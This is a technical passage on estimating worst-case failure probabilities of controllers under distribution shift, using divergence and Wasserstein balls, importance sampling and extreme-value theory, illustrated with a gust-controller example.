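Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, apply the full bound to reachable sets, regions meant to contain a system's state at each time step. A trajectory fails if it leaves its region at any step. They fit the regions to sampled trajectories and perturbed copies of them, then bound the worst-case exit probability by the estimated first term plus r/R. In simulation, they fitted regions to 1,000 trajectories of a two-dimensional system and tested them on 3,000 from a slightly shifted distribution, at most 0.0243 away. The observed exit rate stayed below the bound for all three region shapes.

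That is a weak test if the bound was close to 1. With R = 0.03, the perturbation size in their other experiment, the second term alone would be 0.81. Pantazis and Chong warn that this term can become much larger under larger shifts unless the designer retunes R.

### Why the gust controller is the best case

The gust controller's failure event has a flat boundary, and for normal disturbances this is the most favourable shape possible. The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, which Borell and, separately, Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in the 1970s, concerns how quickly a set grows when one inflates it. Among all sets with nominal probability p under a standard normal distribution, a half-space gains the least. For every width u,

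$$P\big(d(X,A)\le u\big)\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+u\big),$$

with equality for half-spaces.

Raising the failure probability to some level q takes the least transport when the sequences closest to the failure event are moved into it first. By the inequality, any other failure event with the same p has at least as much probability within each distance u as the half-space does, so reaching q never takes more transport than it does for the half-space. The worst-case failure probability q* at a given radius is therefore at least as high for any other agent with the same p. Every agent that fails once in a million episodes under these gusts has q* of at least 0.0033 at a 2-Wasserstein radius of 0.1, however complicated its failure event.

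A controller that fails in both strong headwinds and strong tailwinds, with the same total p, does only slightly worse, at 0.0035. But for the controller with the decimal-place bug, a radius of 0.0003 is enough to make q* equal to 1, because its failure event is a set of extremely thin slices spread throughout the space, and every sequence is within 0.001 of a slice.

The floor also limits what better training can achieve. To keep q* below one in 10,000 at a radius of 0.1, a controller with a flat failure boundary needs a nominal failure probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴. Any other failure event needs a nominal probability at least as small. This is far larger than the 10⁻²²² required for the KL ball of radius 0.05, but it is still too small to confirm by testing.

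### The choice of norm and units

All of these figures use the straight-line distance between gust sequences. Other norms are equally legitimate, such as the sum of the absolute changes over all 100 gusts or the largest change to any single gust. For a flat boundary, Chen and colleagues calculate the distance in any norm by measuring w in the matching *dual norm*. Here w is a list of 100 ones, so its dual norm is 10 for the straight-line distance, 1 for the sum and 100 for the largest change.

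| Distance between sequences | From the windless flight to failure | q* at 2-Wasserstein radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes | 47.53 | 0.00013 |
| Straight line | 4.753 | 0.0033 |
| Largest single change | 0.475 | 0.11 |

With the same simulator, controller and radius, the choice of norm can change the bound by a factor of more than 800. The largest-change norm assigns the same distance to altering one gust as to altering all 100 by that amount, which suits errors that affect every step at once, such as a miscalibrated wind sensor. The sum-of-changes norm adds the changes across steps, so it assigns a large distance to such persistent errors. The isoperimetric floor applies only to the straight-line distance.

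q* also depends on the units of the radius. If the gusts are in metres per second and someone reads the radius of 0.1 as knots, the radius almost halves and q* falls from 0.0033 to 0.0012. A careful modeller will catch that mistake, but there is no correct conversion when a disturbance sequence combines gusts in metres per second with sensor noise in degrees. The modeller has to decide how many degrees of sensor error are as large a change as one metre per second of wind, and q* depends on that decision.

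Standardising the variables does not remove this dependence on the choice of coordinates. Ahn and colleagues change coordinates to convert any normal model into a standard normal one, which leaves the nominal failure probability unchanged. But a Wasserstein ball defined by straight-line distance in the new coordinates generally contains different models from the corresponding ball in the original coordinates. Distance in the new coordinates is in standard deviations, so a given error counts for more in a variable that the simulator assumes to be nearly constant. The f-divergences avoid this problem because a likelihood ratio is the same in any units.

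## How is the bound estimated by simulation?

Formulas give the gust controller's failure probability and its distance to failure. For a real agent, a tester usually has only a simulator and a count of failed episodes.

### Confidence limits on the nominal failure probability

For an f-divergence ball, q* depends on only one unknown, p, and never falls as p rises. A tester who is 95% confident that p is below some limit p̄ can therefore put p̄ into the coin formula and be 95% confident that the result is at least the true q*, without running extra episodes.

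Suppose N episodes produce no failures. If p were as high as p̄, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p̄)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$\bar p = 1-0.05^{1/N}\approx \frac{3}{N},$$

because ln 20 is about 3. If k episodes fail, p̄ is the largest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still have a 5% chance. One failure in a million episodes gives a limit of 4.7 per million.

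Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derive this limit for robot control policies. It depends only on the number of episodes, the number of failures and the confidence level, so it holds for a simulated hand with 20 degrees of freedom as well as for a pendulum. They warn that a tester who picks the best of several policies must correct the limit for that selection. For the best of 50 saved versions of an agent, each with no failures in N episodes, the limit rises from 3/N to about 6.9/N.

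| Episodes without failure | Limit on p | q*, KL radius 0.05 | q*, chi-square radius 0.1 | q*, likelihood ratio at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.016 | 0.0058 | 0.0006 |
| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 0.010 | 0.0018 | 0.00006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.0073 | 0.00055 | 0.000006 |

A hundred times more testing cuts the KL bound by only a little more than half. To see why, differentiate the coin equation. Using the partial derivatives of the two-coin KL divergence given in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026), the slope of q* is

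$$\frac{dq^*}{dp}=\frac{q^*-p}{p(1-p)}\Big/\ln\frac{q^*(1-p)}{p(1-q^*)}.$$

With a KL ball and small p and q*, a 1% change in p therefore changes q* by about 1/ln(q*/p) percent, which is 0.11% for the gust controller. A rough estimate of p is then enough, and a better one would help the tester little. With a chi-square ball, q* grows roughly with the square root of p, and with a likelihood-ratio limit it is proportional to p.

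The plug-in step also works with other kinds of confidence limit. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) starts from a high-confidence bound on a learned policy's expected cost in environments like those it trained in, then uses a KL inequality to extend the bound to every test distribution within a stated divergence of the training distribution.

### Reaching rare failures with fewer episodes

A tester may not be able to run a million clean episodes. *Importance sampling*, which Uesato and colleagues used on their humanoids, samples from a distribution that makes failures common, then weights each failure by the ratio of its probability under the nominal model to its probability under the sampling distribution.

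If the tester draws every gust for the gust controller with mean 0.4753 instead of 0, half the episodes fail, and about 2,100 episodes are enough to estimate p to within 10% with 95% confidence. Plain sampling needs about 380 million. The perfect sampling distribution would be the nominal model conditioned on failure, but, as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out, constructing it requires knowing p, which the tester is trying to estimate.

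The estimate can be too low if the new distribution almost never produces some kinds of failure. Suppose the controller also fails in strong tailwinds. Episodes drawn with a headwind of 0.4753 per gust will almost never include such a failure, so the estimate will miss half the failure probability, and the scatter of the results will not reveal the error. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) shows that common black-box methods can underestimate failure probabilities in this way without the error being detected. Its own method produces an upper bound instead, but assumes that strengthening a disturbance never turns a failure into a success.

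Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, make a weaker assumption and pay for it in episodes. They draw a fraction α of the samples from a distribution aimed at suspected failures and the rest from the nominal model, so no weight exceeds W = 1/(1 − α). Binomial limits do not apply to weighted failures, so they use a concentration inequality. With confidence 1 − β,

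$$p\ \le\ \bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)},$$

where Z̄ is the average weighted failure and V̂ its sample variance. They tested this on a car that has to brake behind another, and the bound closed in on the true failure probability at a rate of about 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for the binomial limit.

At very low failure rates, the last term dominates. It is about 17/N at 95% confidence when half the gust episodes are drawn from each distribution. A million episodes would estimate p to within 1%, but the guaranteed limit would be about 18 per million, compared with 3 per million from a million failure-free episodes of plain sampling. The limit is higher because it allows for failures in regions that the targeted distribution rarely samples. Even so, using 18 per million in the KL formula raises q* only from 0.0064 to 0.0095.

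### Two rare quantities for a Wasserstein ball

For a Wasserstein ball, we first estimate the width u* and then the nominal probability of the inflated failure set. Both estimates depend on rare sequences, and an error in the width also affects the estimated probability.

Ahn and Zheng (2023), in *Conditional Importance Sampling for Convex Rare-Event Sets*, measured how much the width matters. In their example, a traveller crosses a network of five roads with random travel times, and the rare event is arriving before a tight deadline. With 100,000 samples for each step, plain sampling for both steps estimated the worst-case probability with a 95% error of 35%. Importance sampling for the probability alone reduced the error to 15%, and importance sampling for both steps reduced it to 0.83%. The worst-case probability over a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.001 was about 0.00084, while the nominal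 probability was 1.5 in a million. Most of the computing time was spent finding each sample's distance to the rare event, which required solving a small optimization problem.

### Distributionally Robust Importance Sampling

Ahn and colleagues combine the two steps in Distributionally Robust Importance Sampling (DRIS), which assumes a standard normal nominal model, a convex failure event and a 2-Wasserstein ball. If the coordinates are rotated so that the failing sequence nearest the origin lies on the first axis, at distance D, then every point within distance u of the failure event has a first coordinate of at least a = D − u, because the event is convex.

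The method samples only beyond that surface. It sets

$$X_1=a+\frac{Y}{a},$$

where Y follows the standard exponential distribution, and draws the other coordinates from the standard normal as usual. This choice works because the tail of a normal variable beyond a high level a looks nearly exponential, with mean excess 1/a. The likelihood ratio of each sample is

$$L=\frac{1}{a\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{a^2}{2}-\frac{Y^2}{2a^2}\Big).$$

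The algorithm draws all its random numbers once. For any trial width u, it moves the same samples to the matching surface, computes their distances d to failure and averages d²L over the samples with d ≤ u. This average estimates how much of the radius a plan of width u would use. An ordinary root search then finds, without new simulation, the smallest u at which the average exceeds the squared radius. Finally, the algorithm averages L over the samples within that width to estimate q*.

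Reusing the samples also cancels some of the error. If the samples put too much weight near failure, the estimated cost of moving sequences is too high. The root search then returns a width that is too small, which partly offsets the excess weight. In the large-sample variance, each sample's contribution has a factor of 1 − d²/u², so samples near the edge of the inflated set contribute almost nothing.

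For the gust controller at radius 0.1, about 1,000 samples give q* to within 1%, against more than a million for plain sampling.

The relative error of an estimate is its standard error divided by the quantity being estimated. Ahn and colleagues prove that DRIS has *vanishing relative error*, meaning that with a fixed number of episodes, its relative error shrinks towards zero as the event becomes rarer. With plain sampling, the relative error grows without limit. The theorem is a large-sample result, so it gives approximate confidence intervals rather than the finite-sample guarantee of the binomial limit.

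The first experiment used a wedge-shaped failure event in two dimensions, a radius of 0.001, and 100 runs of ten million samples each. The tip of the wedge ranged from 2 to 5 standard deviations from the origin.

| Distance to wedge | Worst-case probability | 95% error, plain sampling | 95% error, DRIS | Variance reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0024 | 1.13% | 0.16% | 48 |
| 3 | 0.00024 | 2.97% | 0.13% | 559 |
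| 4 | 0.000023 | 7.80% | 0.08% | 10,108 |
| 5 | 0.0000031 | 19.91% | 0.04% | 220,943 |

DRIS took longer to run, and its advantage at distance 5 was about 25,000-fold after adjusting for time. The second experiment estimated the probability of a large loss on a portfolio of options on five assets, with a radius of 0.01. At the rarest setting, the worst-case probability was 4.4 in a million, and DRIS reduced the variance about 228,000-fold. Much of the gain comes from importance sampling in general. *Exponential twisting*, an older method that shifts the sampling distribution towards the rare event, reduced the variance 78,000-fold on the wedge and 145,000-fold on the portfolio, though it has no comparable proof for these problems.

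### Why learned agents are harder

DRIS requires the location of the nearest failure and the distance from every sample to the failure event. For a learned agent, every sample would need its own search for the nearest failing sequence, which brings the risk, described earlier, of setting q* too low.

The requirement that the failure event be convex is equally restrictive. If a controller fails in both headwinds and tailwinds, its failure event has two separate pieces, and DRIS would sample only one of them. Ahn and Zheng's earlier method can cover a union of convex pieces by mixing one sampling distribution for each, but the user has to list the pieces. Ahn and colleagues say the framework extends to other elliptical distributions, whose contours are ellipsoids like those of the normal, but they have not verified its efficiency for those distributions.

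### Tightening the failure threshold

Another approach avoids calculating distances to failure but doesn't give the exact worst case. Many simulators return a safety margin H, such as the smallest gap between a vehicle and an obstacle during the episode, with failure when H is negative. Suppose H has a *Lipschitz constant* L, meaning that moving the disturbance sequence by a distance d changes H by at most L·d. Then every sequence within distance r of failure has a margin of at most L·r. The tester can sample the nominal model and count the episodes with margins of at most L·r, rather than below zero.

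Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, use this to bound the worst case over an ∞-Wasserstein ball, which limits the longest move rather than the average one:

$$\sup_{Q} Q(H<0)\ \le\ P(H\le L\,r).$$

For the gust controller, H is 47.53 minus the sum of the gusts, and L = 10. For an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1, the threshold tightens by 1 and the bound is 1.6 per million, compared with 3,300 per million for the 2-Wasserstein ball. The bound is smaller because no flight may move further than 0.1, which makes the worst case a steady headwind of 0.01 per gust. An ∞-Wasserstein ball of any finite radius also excludes the gusts with a correlation of 0.01, because producing their most extreme sequences takes arbitrarily long moves.

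The tightened threshold can also help with ordinary Wasserstein balls. In the two-term bound, the tester counts episodes with H ≤ L·R and adds r/R. For the gust controller, with a 1-Wasserstein radius of 0.1 and R = 2.3, these are the episodes with sums above 24.5. They make up about 0.7% of episodes, so a few thousand runs are enough for a good estimate.

Cherenson and colleagues build the method into a safety filter called DRS-gatekeeper. A fast controller drives the vehicle, and a cautious backup controller can take over. At each decision, the filter considers several candidate times for switching to the backup and simulates N episodes for each. It counts the episodes that fall below the tightened threshold and computes a binomial upper limit, corrected for the number of candidates. It then chooses the latest switching time whose limit is low enough.

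The theorem guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the selected plan fails with probability at most ε. It requires the true noise distribution to lie in the ball, the Lipschitz constant to be valid and the backup controller to keep the vehicle inside a known safe region with high probability. Without a verified backup controller, the guarantee covers only the simulated horizon. The guarantee also applies to one decision at a time, and extending it to a whole journey requires splitting the allowed risk and error across decisions, which makes the filter more conservative.

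They first tested a simple steered vehicle avoiding two obstacles. Over 100 trials at each setting, the chosen plan met its failure limit in 94% to 100% of cases, against a target of 90%. They chose the nominal noise to lie within the stated radius of the true noise, so these trials test the statistics but not the choice of radius. In a comparison from 25 random starting states, the vehicle stayed safe in 96% of runs with DRS-gatekeeper and in at most 28% with each of four other methods. For two of those four, a run also counted as unsafe if the solver found no solution.

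The sample size limits what the filter can certify. With 1,000 episodes for each of 50 candidate switching times and 99% confidence, a candidate with no failures gets an upper limit of about 0.85% on its failure probability. When Cherenson and colleagues set ε to 1%, half of that was reserved for the backup controller, leaving about 0.5%, so no switching time could pass. The vehicle always used the backup controller and never reached its goal. With the same confidence level and number of candidates, certifying one failure in a million would take at least 8.5 million episodes per candidate.

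In a racing simulation with noise drawn from recorded driving data, the filter raised the share of safe half laps from 76% to 92% over 50 trials, using a Lipschitz constant estimated from 100 earlier laps. For an F-16 flying through a canyon, it raised the share of safe flights from 40% to 88%, with the constant fixed at 50 rather than estimated. Six of the 50 flights were still unsafe, although ε was 5%. The theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to single decisions and because the F-16's hand-designed backup controller was not formally verified.

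## How loose does the bound become as failures get rarer?

Simulation can estimate q* to within a percent, but the estimate is useful only if q* changes with the agent's safety. Suppose engineers build weaker and stronger versions of the gust controller, with failure boundaries between 2.3 and 6.0 standard deviations from the windless flight. Their nominal failure probabilities range from one in 100 to one in a billion. The worst cases over a KL ball of radius 0.05 and a chi-square ball of radius 0.1 are as follows.

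| Nominal failure probability | q*, KL | Inflation factor, KL | q*, chi-square | Inflation factor, chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.055 | 5.5 | 0.041 | 4.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.013 | 130 | 0.0033 | 33 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0064 | 6,400 | 0.00032 | 320 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0036 | 3.6 million | 0.00001 | 10,000 |

At one failure in 100, the two balls give similar answers, but their answers differ widely when failures are much rarer. Cutting the controller's failure rate in simulation a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a billion, lowers its KL bound by a factor of only 1.8. To halve the KL bound of the one-in-a-million controller, the engineers would have to cut its nominal failure rate nearly 5,000-fold, and halving the bound again would take a further 11-million-fold cut. For very safe agents, the KL bound depends mostly on the radius, and shrinking the radius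 from 0.05 to 0.005 lowers the bound more than sevenfold without any change to the controller.

The chi-square bound improves 32-fold when the controller becomes a thousand times safer. That is far better, although its inflation factor still keeps growing.

### Why some bounds fall faster than others

Raising the failure probability from p to q uses up part of the radius, and how much depends on the distance. In a KL ball, it uses roughly ln(q/p) of the radius per unit of added probability. In a chi-square ball the rate is about q/p, which grows much faster as p shrinks. In a total variation ball the rate is 1 however small p is, so the worst-case failure probability can exceed p by the full radius even when failures are very rare.

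Birghila and colleagues prove a general version. When p is tiny, nearly all of the radius goes on the failing sequences, and the coin condition reduces to p·f(q/p) ≈ r. Solving for q gives

$$q^*\approx p\,f^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r}{p}\right),$$

where f⁻¹(y) is the likelihood ratio above 1 at which f reaches y. If f(t) grows like t^k with k above 1, q* shrinks like p^{1−1/k}. Chi-square has k = 2, which produces the square root.

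The rule needs f to grow faster than in proportion to t. If f(t)/t instead levels off at a constant c, the worst case stops falling altogether and settles at the value ℓ that solves

$$c\,\ell+f(1-\ell)=r.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrised variant of KL, has this problem, as does the squared Hellinger distance, for which the equation gives the floor of 2r − r² found earlier. For total variation, f has a kink that violates the proof's smoothness condition, but the exact formula p + r shows that the bound still has a floor, at r.

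Ahn and colleagues prove that, for a 2-Wasserstein ball of radius r around a standard normal model, q* is eventually at least about r²/D² as failures get rarer, where D is the distance from the windless episode to the nearest failure. This is because moving a random fraction ε of all episodes to their nearest failing points requires a squared distance of about εD², so a radius of r allows ε = r²/D². The two-term bound described earlier shows that q* also falls at least this fast. Since D² is close to 2 ln(1/p) for very rare failures, the Wasserstein bound eventually falls as slowly as the KL bound.

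| Ball | q* when p is very small | Improvement when p falls from one in a million to one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | r | almost none |
| KL, radius 0.05 | r / ln(1/p) | 1.8 times |
| 2-Wasserstein, radius 0.1, normal model | r²/D² | 2.4 times |
| Chi-square, radius 0.1 | √(rp) | 32 times |
| Rényi of order 5, radius 0.05 | proportional to p^{4/5} | 250 times |
| Likelihood ratio at most λ | λp | 1,000 times |

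These rates describe the far tail and can be misleading at the failure rates that matter in practice. For the controller with a one-in-a-million failure probability, r²/D² is 0.00044, but the exact 2-Wasserstein worst case is 0.0033, because the optimal transport plan turns near misses into failures first, rather than flights chosen at random.

Birghila and colleagues found something similar in 2,167 large Danish fire insurance claims from the 1980s. They fitted a tail to the largest 5% of the claims and compared two balls around it, one based on a Wasserstein distance and the other on the Hellinger divergence of order 2.86, a relative of chi-square. The Wasserstein ball gave the higher worst-case losses in their plots. But by their formulas, the worst-case probability of a loss above x eventually shrinks like x^{−1.5} for the Wasserstein ball and only like x^{−1.32} for the Hellinger ball,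 so the Hellinger ball gives the higher probability when x is large enough.

### Heavier tails than the simulator's

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, addresses the same problem by extrapolating the distribution of disturbances past the largest recorded observations. An engineer with 200 years of New York wind records may need the wind speed that is exceeded there only once in 1,000 years on average. The standard method fits one of three types of tail. The first type ends at a finite limit. Light tails, such as those of the normal and exponential distributions, fall faster than any inverse power of the loss. Heavy tails fall like an inverse power, so a loss twice as large is perhaps an eighth as likely.

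Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, put a ball around the fitted model and compute, for every x, the highest probability of exceeding x under any model in the ball. They ask which of the three extreme value types the resulting worst-case tail belongs to.

With a Rényi ball of order α above 1, the worst-case tail has the same type as the fitted tail, but a heavy tail gets heavier. If the fitted tail falls like 1/x^m, the worst-case tail falls like 1/x^{m(α−1)/α}, so at order 2 a 1/x⁴ tail becomes a 1/x² tail. The radius of the ball changes the height of the worst-case tail but not its exponent.

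KL balls give much looser bounds. However small the radius, a light tail that falls like e^{−x} has a worst-case tail that falls like 1/x, which is heavy enough to have an infinite average. For a heavy tail, the worst case decays only like one over the logarithm of x. Blanchet and Murthy call such decay unrealistically slow and regard an infinite worst-case loss as neither useful nor interesting. They suggest adjusting the order α, with values near 1 for modellers who distrust their fitted tail.

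The gust sums are normal, so their tails are light. Over the KL ball of radius 0.05, the worst-case probability that the sum exceeds x standard deviations falls roughly as 0.1/x². Doubling the controller's distance to failure, from 4.75 to 9.5 standard deviations, would cut its nominal failure rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²¹, but its worst-case rate only from 0.0064 to 0.0012.

### Doubting only how extremes combine

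A modeller may trust the tail of each disturbance and doubt only whether large values occur together. Engelke and Ivanovs (2017), in *Robust Bounds in Multivariate Extremes*, build a ball for this case. They rescale every variable so that its chance of exceeding a high level t is 1/t, and they take these individual tails as correct. The ball contains alternative *spectral distributions*, which describe how an extreme total divides among the variables. Each one must keep the average shares that the individual tails require.

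For two variables, the probability that at least one exceeds t is then approximately

$$P(Z_1>t \text{ or } Z_2>t)\approx \frac{2A}{t},\qquad \tfrac12\le A\le 1,$$

where A measures dependence. It is ½ when the extremes always coincide and 1 when they never do. No alternative can change the 1/t rate, and the inflation factor cannot exceed 2, whatever the radius. Here a distributionally robust bound stays tight at every level of rarity.

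The result depends on the kind of failure, though. An agent that can handle a violent gust or a large sensor error, but not both together, fails with probability of about 2(1 − A)/t. If the nominal model has A = 0.95, the true failure rate could be ten times the nominal estimate. If it has A = 1, the nominal estimate is zero, and the ratio of the true rate to the nominal estimate has no upper limit.

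Engelke and Ivanovs also give a simple upper bound with the same square-root form as the chi-square formula. Each extra condition on the averages tightens this bound or leaves it unchanged. They tested their bounds on simulated data, deliberately fitting the wrong family of dependence models to 500 extreme observations out of 20,000, and compared them with a 95% bootstrap interval, which refits the model to random resamples of the data. In their first experiment, the bootstrap interval missed the true curve over most of its range, while the robust bounds contained it everywhere. The bootstrap measures how much the fitted curve would vary with different data, but it assumes that the family is right.

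The robust bounds benefited from an accurate radius, which Engelke and Ivanovs estimated from the data at 0.34, when the true distance was 0.35. In their second experiment, the fitted density vanished at the ends of its range. An ordinary second-order Rényi ball would have excluded most alternatives there, so they switched to a distance that weights all parts of the range equally.

### Light tails, heavy tails and two different questions

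Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, measures inflation in the size of losses instead of their probability. The main example is conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst fraction β of cases. Over a Wasserstein ball of radius r, the worst case increases the largest losses by r/β for the 1-Wasserstein distance and by r/√β for the 2-Wasserstein distance, regardless of the nominal tail.

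Under the simulator, the gust sums in the gust controller's worst millionth of flights average 4.9 standard deviations. A 2-Wasserstein radius of 0.1 allows a shift of 0.1/0.001 = 100, which raises the worst-case average to about 105. Each of the 100 gusts would then average more than ten standard deviations. For a heavy-tailed loss whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, the worst millionth averages 150, and the same shift raises this to 250. The average therefore grows by a factor of 21 for the light tail and 1.7 for the heavy one. Deo proves more generally that, as β goes to zero, worst-case risk grows as a fixed power of the nominal risk for heavy tails and faster than any power for light tails.

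Divergences that grow like a power, such as chi-square, reverse the pattern. By the square-root rule, the worst-case probability of exceeding a level over a chi-square ball of radius 0.1 is one in a million when the nominal probability is about 10⁻¹¹. For the gust sum, this raises the level from 4.75 standard deviations to 6.7, a factor of about √2. For the 1/x³ loss, it raises the level from 100 to about 4,600. Deo shows that the inflation factor tends to a constant for light tails and keeps growing for heavy ones.

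With a KL ball around a heavy-tailed nominal model, the worst-case conditional value-at-risk is infinite at any radius. It is finite for the gust sum because normal tails are light enough, but in the worst case the sum still exceeds 316 standard deviations with probability one in a million.

Deo notes that a modeller could control the inflation by shrinking the radius as β falls. But this requires knowing how the tail behaves, and the ball was meant to protect against not knowing that. He redesigns the ambiguity set instead.

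In *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, Huang, Lam and Liu (2024) study how the probability that a sum of independent inputs exceeds a high level changes when the model of each input lacks its tail. They conclude that heavy-tailed problems are much more vulnerable than light-tailed ones, which seems to conflict with Deo's Wasserstein result.

Their explanation is that a light-tailed sum usually becomes large through many small contributions, so the far tail of any single input hardly matters. For example, when the gust controller fails, the gusts average only about 0.48 standard deviations. Removing the strongest 0.1% of gusts from the simulator lowers the controller's failure rate from 1 per million to about 0.7 per million. A heavy-tailed sum usually becomes large through one enormous input, so a model that cuts off inputs of that size misses almost all of the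 probability of a large sum.

Huang and colleagues checked this by cutting off each input at the level it exceeds once in 1,000 draws, in problems where the true probability was about one in 100,000. In two heavy-tailed cases, the estimate missed nearly all of that probability. They also replaced the true input distribution with recorded samples. For sums of ten inputs, 1,000 samples gave reasonable estimates with light tails, but with the heavy tails they tried, 100,000 were too few and a million were barely enough. Bootstrap intervals did not reveal the error, because every resample lacked the same extreme values.

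Huang and colleagues study how far p is from the truth when the simulator leaves out the inputs' tails, while Deo studies how far q* rises above the nominal value when the tester adds a ball of fixed radius. With a light-tailed simulator, p is close to the truth only if the real inputs are light-tailed too. A Wasserstein ball of any positive radius around such a simulator also contains heavy-tailed models, and these raise q* well above the nominal value. Much of the inflation Deo finds therefore comes from allowing for the case Huang and colleagues consider dangerous, in which the real inputs have heavier tails than the simulator's.

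Huang and colleagues found that a standard estimate of tail heaviness flagged the problems where the bootstrap was overconfident. A tester with plenty of gust records could use the same check before deciding how much heavy-tailed weather the ball should include, but it would reveal little about events rarer than any in the records.

### Exact, but for which model?

The f-divergence and Wasserstein values of q* are the exact maxima over their sets. They are therefore not loose in the sense of exceeding the true maximum, and better mathematics cannot lower them.

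When people call the bound loose, they usually mean that the worst-case distribution is implausible. The KL worst case shifts probability into this particular controller's failure region, so the inflation can look like an artefact of that choice.

The bound is loose only partly because the worst-case model is aimed at the controller. Blanchet and Murthy show that every KL ball around the usual models contains one distribution whose tail probability is at least of order 1/ln²(1/p) at every threshold. For example, suppose the sum of the gusts follows the simulator on 92.3% of flights. On the other 7.7%, it follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavy tails, on the same scale. This model lies within a KL radius of 0.05 and is not tailored to any controller. Under it, the one-in-a-million controller fails about 680 times per million flights, and the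 one-in-a-billion controller fails about 360 times per million.

Removing the aiming therefore lowers the worst case about tenfold, from 0.0064 to 0.00068. But a controller that is a thousand times safer in simulation is still only about 1.9 times safer under this one fixed weather model.

Defenders of the bound can also argue that calling the worst-case model implausible is a judgement, and that no data rule the model out. Blanchet and Murthy cite a warning from the extreme-value literature that the usual measures of uncertainty are only lower bounds, because the extrapolation rests on assumptions nobody can verify. In the gust example, even if the worst-case model were true, a log of 100 real flights would have a 52% chance of containing no failing sequence, and the harmless sequences would look normal.

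That argument weakens as real flights accumulate. After about 465 flights without a failing sequence, a tester could reject the KL worst case with 95% confidence. If the controller itself flew all 465 without failing, those flights would also bound its real failure rate at 0.0064 directly, without a simulator or a ball. Matching the chi-square figure of 0.00032 this way would take about 9,400 flights. Both counts assume the logged flights are independent draws from the weather the controller will face.

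## Which sets of disturbance models keep the bound useful for rare failures?

Shrinking a KL ball lowers the bound for one controller, but the inflation factor still climbs as controllers get safer. A different kind of set can slow that climb or stop it. Under an alternative Q, the failure probability is the nominal average of the likelihood ratio L over the failure event, so

$$\frac{q}{p}=\mathbb{E}_P[L\mid A].$$

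The inflation factor is therefore the average likelihood ratio among failing sequences. For the gust controller, that average can reach about 6,400 within a KL ball of radius 0.05.

Splitting the failing sequences at some ratio λ gives a bound that holds for every Q:

$$q\ \le\ \lambda p+Q(L>\lambda).$$

The last term is the real probability of meeting a sequence whose probability the simulator underestimates by more than a factor of λ. For the headwind of 0.1 per gust and λ = 100, the bound is 100 + 20 = 120 failures per million, and the true rate is 87. To use the bound, a tester must know that such sequences occur in no more than about 20 real flights per million. Every set below involves some assumption of this kind, and an ordinary flight log is too short to check it.

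### Capping the likelihood ratio

The simplest claim is that L never exceeds λ, which keeps the inflation factor at λ however rare the failure is.

Birrell and colleagues call this restriction "untenable" in many cases because it forces the real density to fall at least as fast as the nominal one. In *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures*, Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2024) make the same objection in finance, where a cap excludes every distribution with a heavier tail than the nominal model, although heavy-tailed losses are often the ones a risk manager fears. The correlated gusts violate every cap, as the headwind does.

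A cap is easy to justify when the engineers doubt only the proportions of a mixture. Suppose the simulator draws each episode from one of 20 weather regimes with equal probability. The engineers trust the model of each regime but don't know how often each one occurs. Changing the proportions can make a sequence at most 20 times as probable, so λ = 20. If the simulator's failure rate is one in a million, the rate under any other proportions is at most 20 in a million.

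Engineers can also simulate a wider range of disturbances until a cap becomes credible. If half the simulated episodes have independent gusts and half have gusts with a correlation of 0.01, then λ = 2 covers both gust models and every mixture of them. But this raises the nominal failure probability to 190 per million and the bound to 381.

When a disturbance model exceeds the cap, the consequences depend on where it does so. A headwind of 0.01 per gust exceeds λ = 2 only when the gusts sum to about 70 or more, which adds roughly three in a trillion to the bound. Under a headwind of 0.1 per gust, the controller fails 87 times per million, while the bound for λ = 2 is only 2 per million.

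### Limiting the high moments with a Rényi ball

A Rényi ball of order α admits unbounded ratios but limits the average of L^α. Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product by a product of higher-order averages, turns that limit into a bound on failure:

$$q=\mathbb{E}_P[L\,\mathbf 1_A]\ \le\ \big(\mathbb{E}_P[L^\alpha]\big)^{1/\alpha}\,p^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

Here **1**_A equals 1 on failing sequences and 0 elsewhere. By the definition of Rényi divergence, the first factor is exp((α−1)/α · D_α(Q‖P)), so over a ball of radius r

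$$q^*\ \le\ p^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}\,r\Big).$$

The inflation factor grows at most like (1/p)^{1/α}. For a one-in-a-million failure, that power is 1,000 at order 2 and 16 at order 5.

The steady headwind of about 0.03 per gust has a KL divergence of 0.05 from the simulator and makes the controller fail 4.6 times per million. For a shift in the mean of a normal distribution, the Rényi divergence of order α is α times the KL divergence. The table gives the bound when each ball is just large enough to include this headwind.

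| Order α | Radius | Bound on failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 1,050 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 19 |
| 16.6 | 0.83 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 160 |

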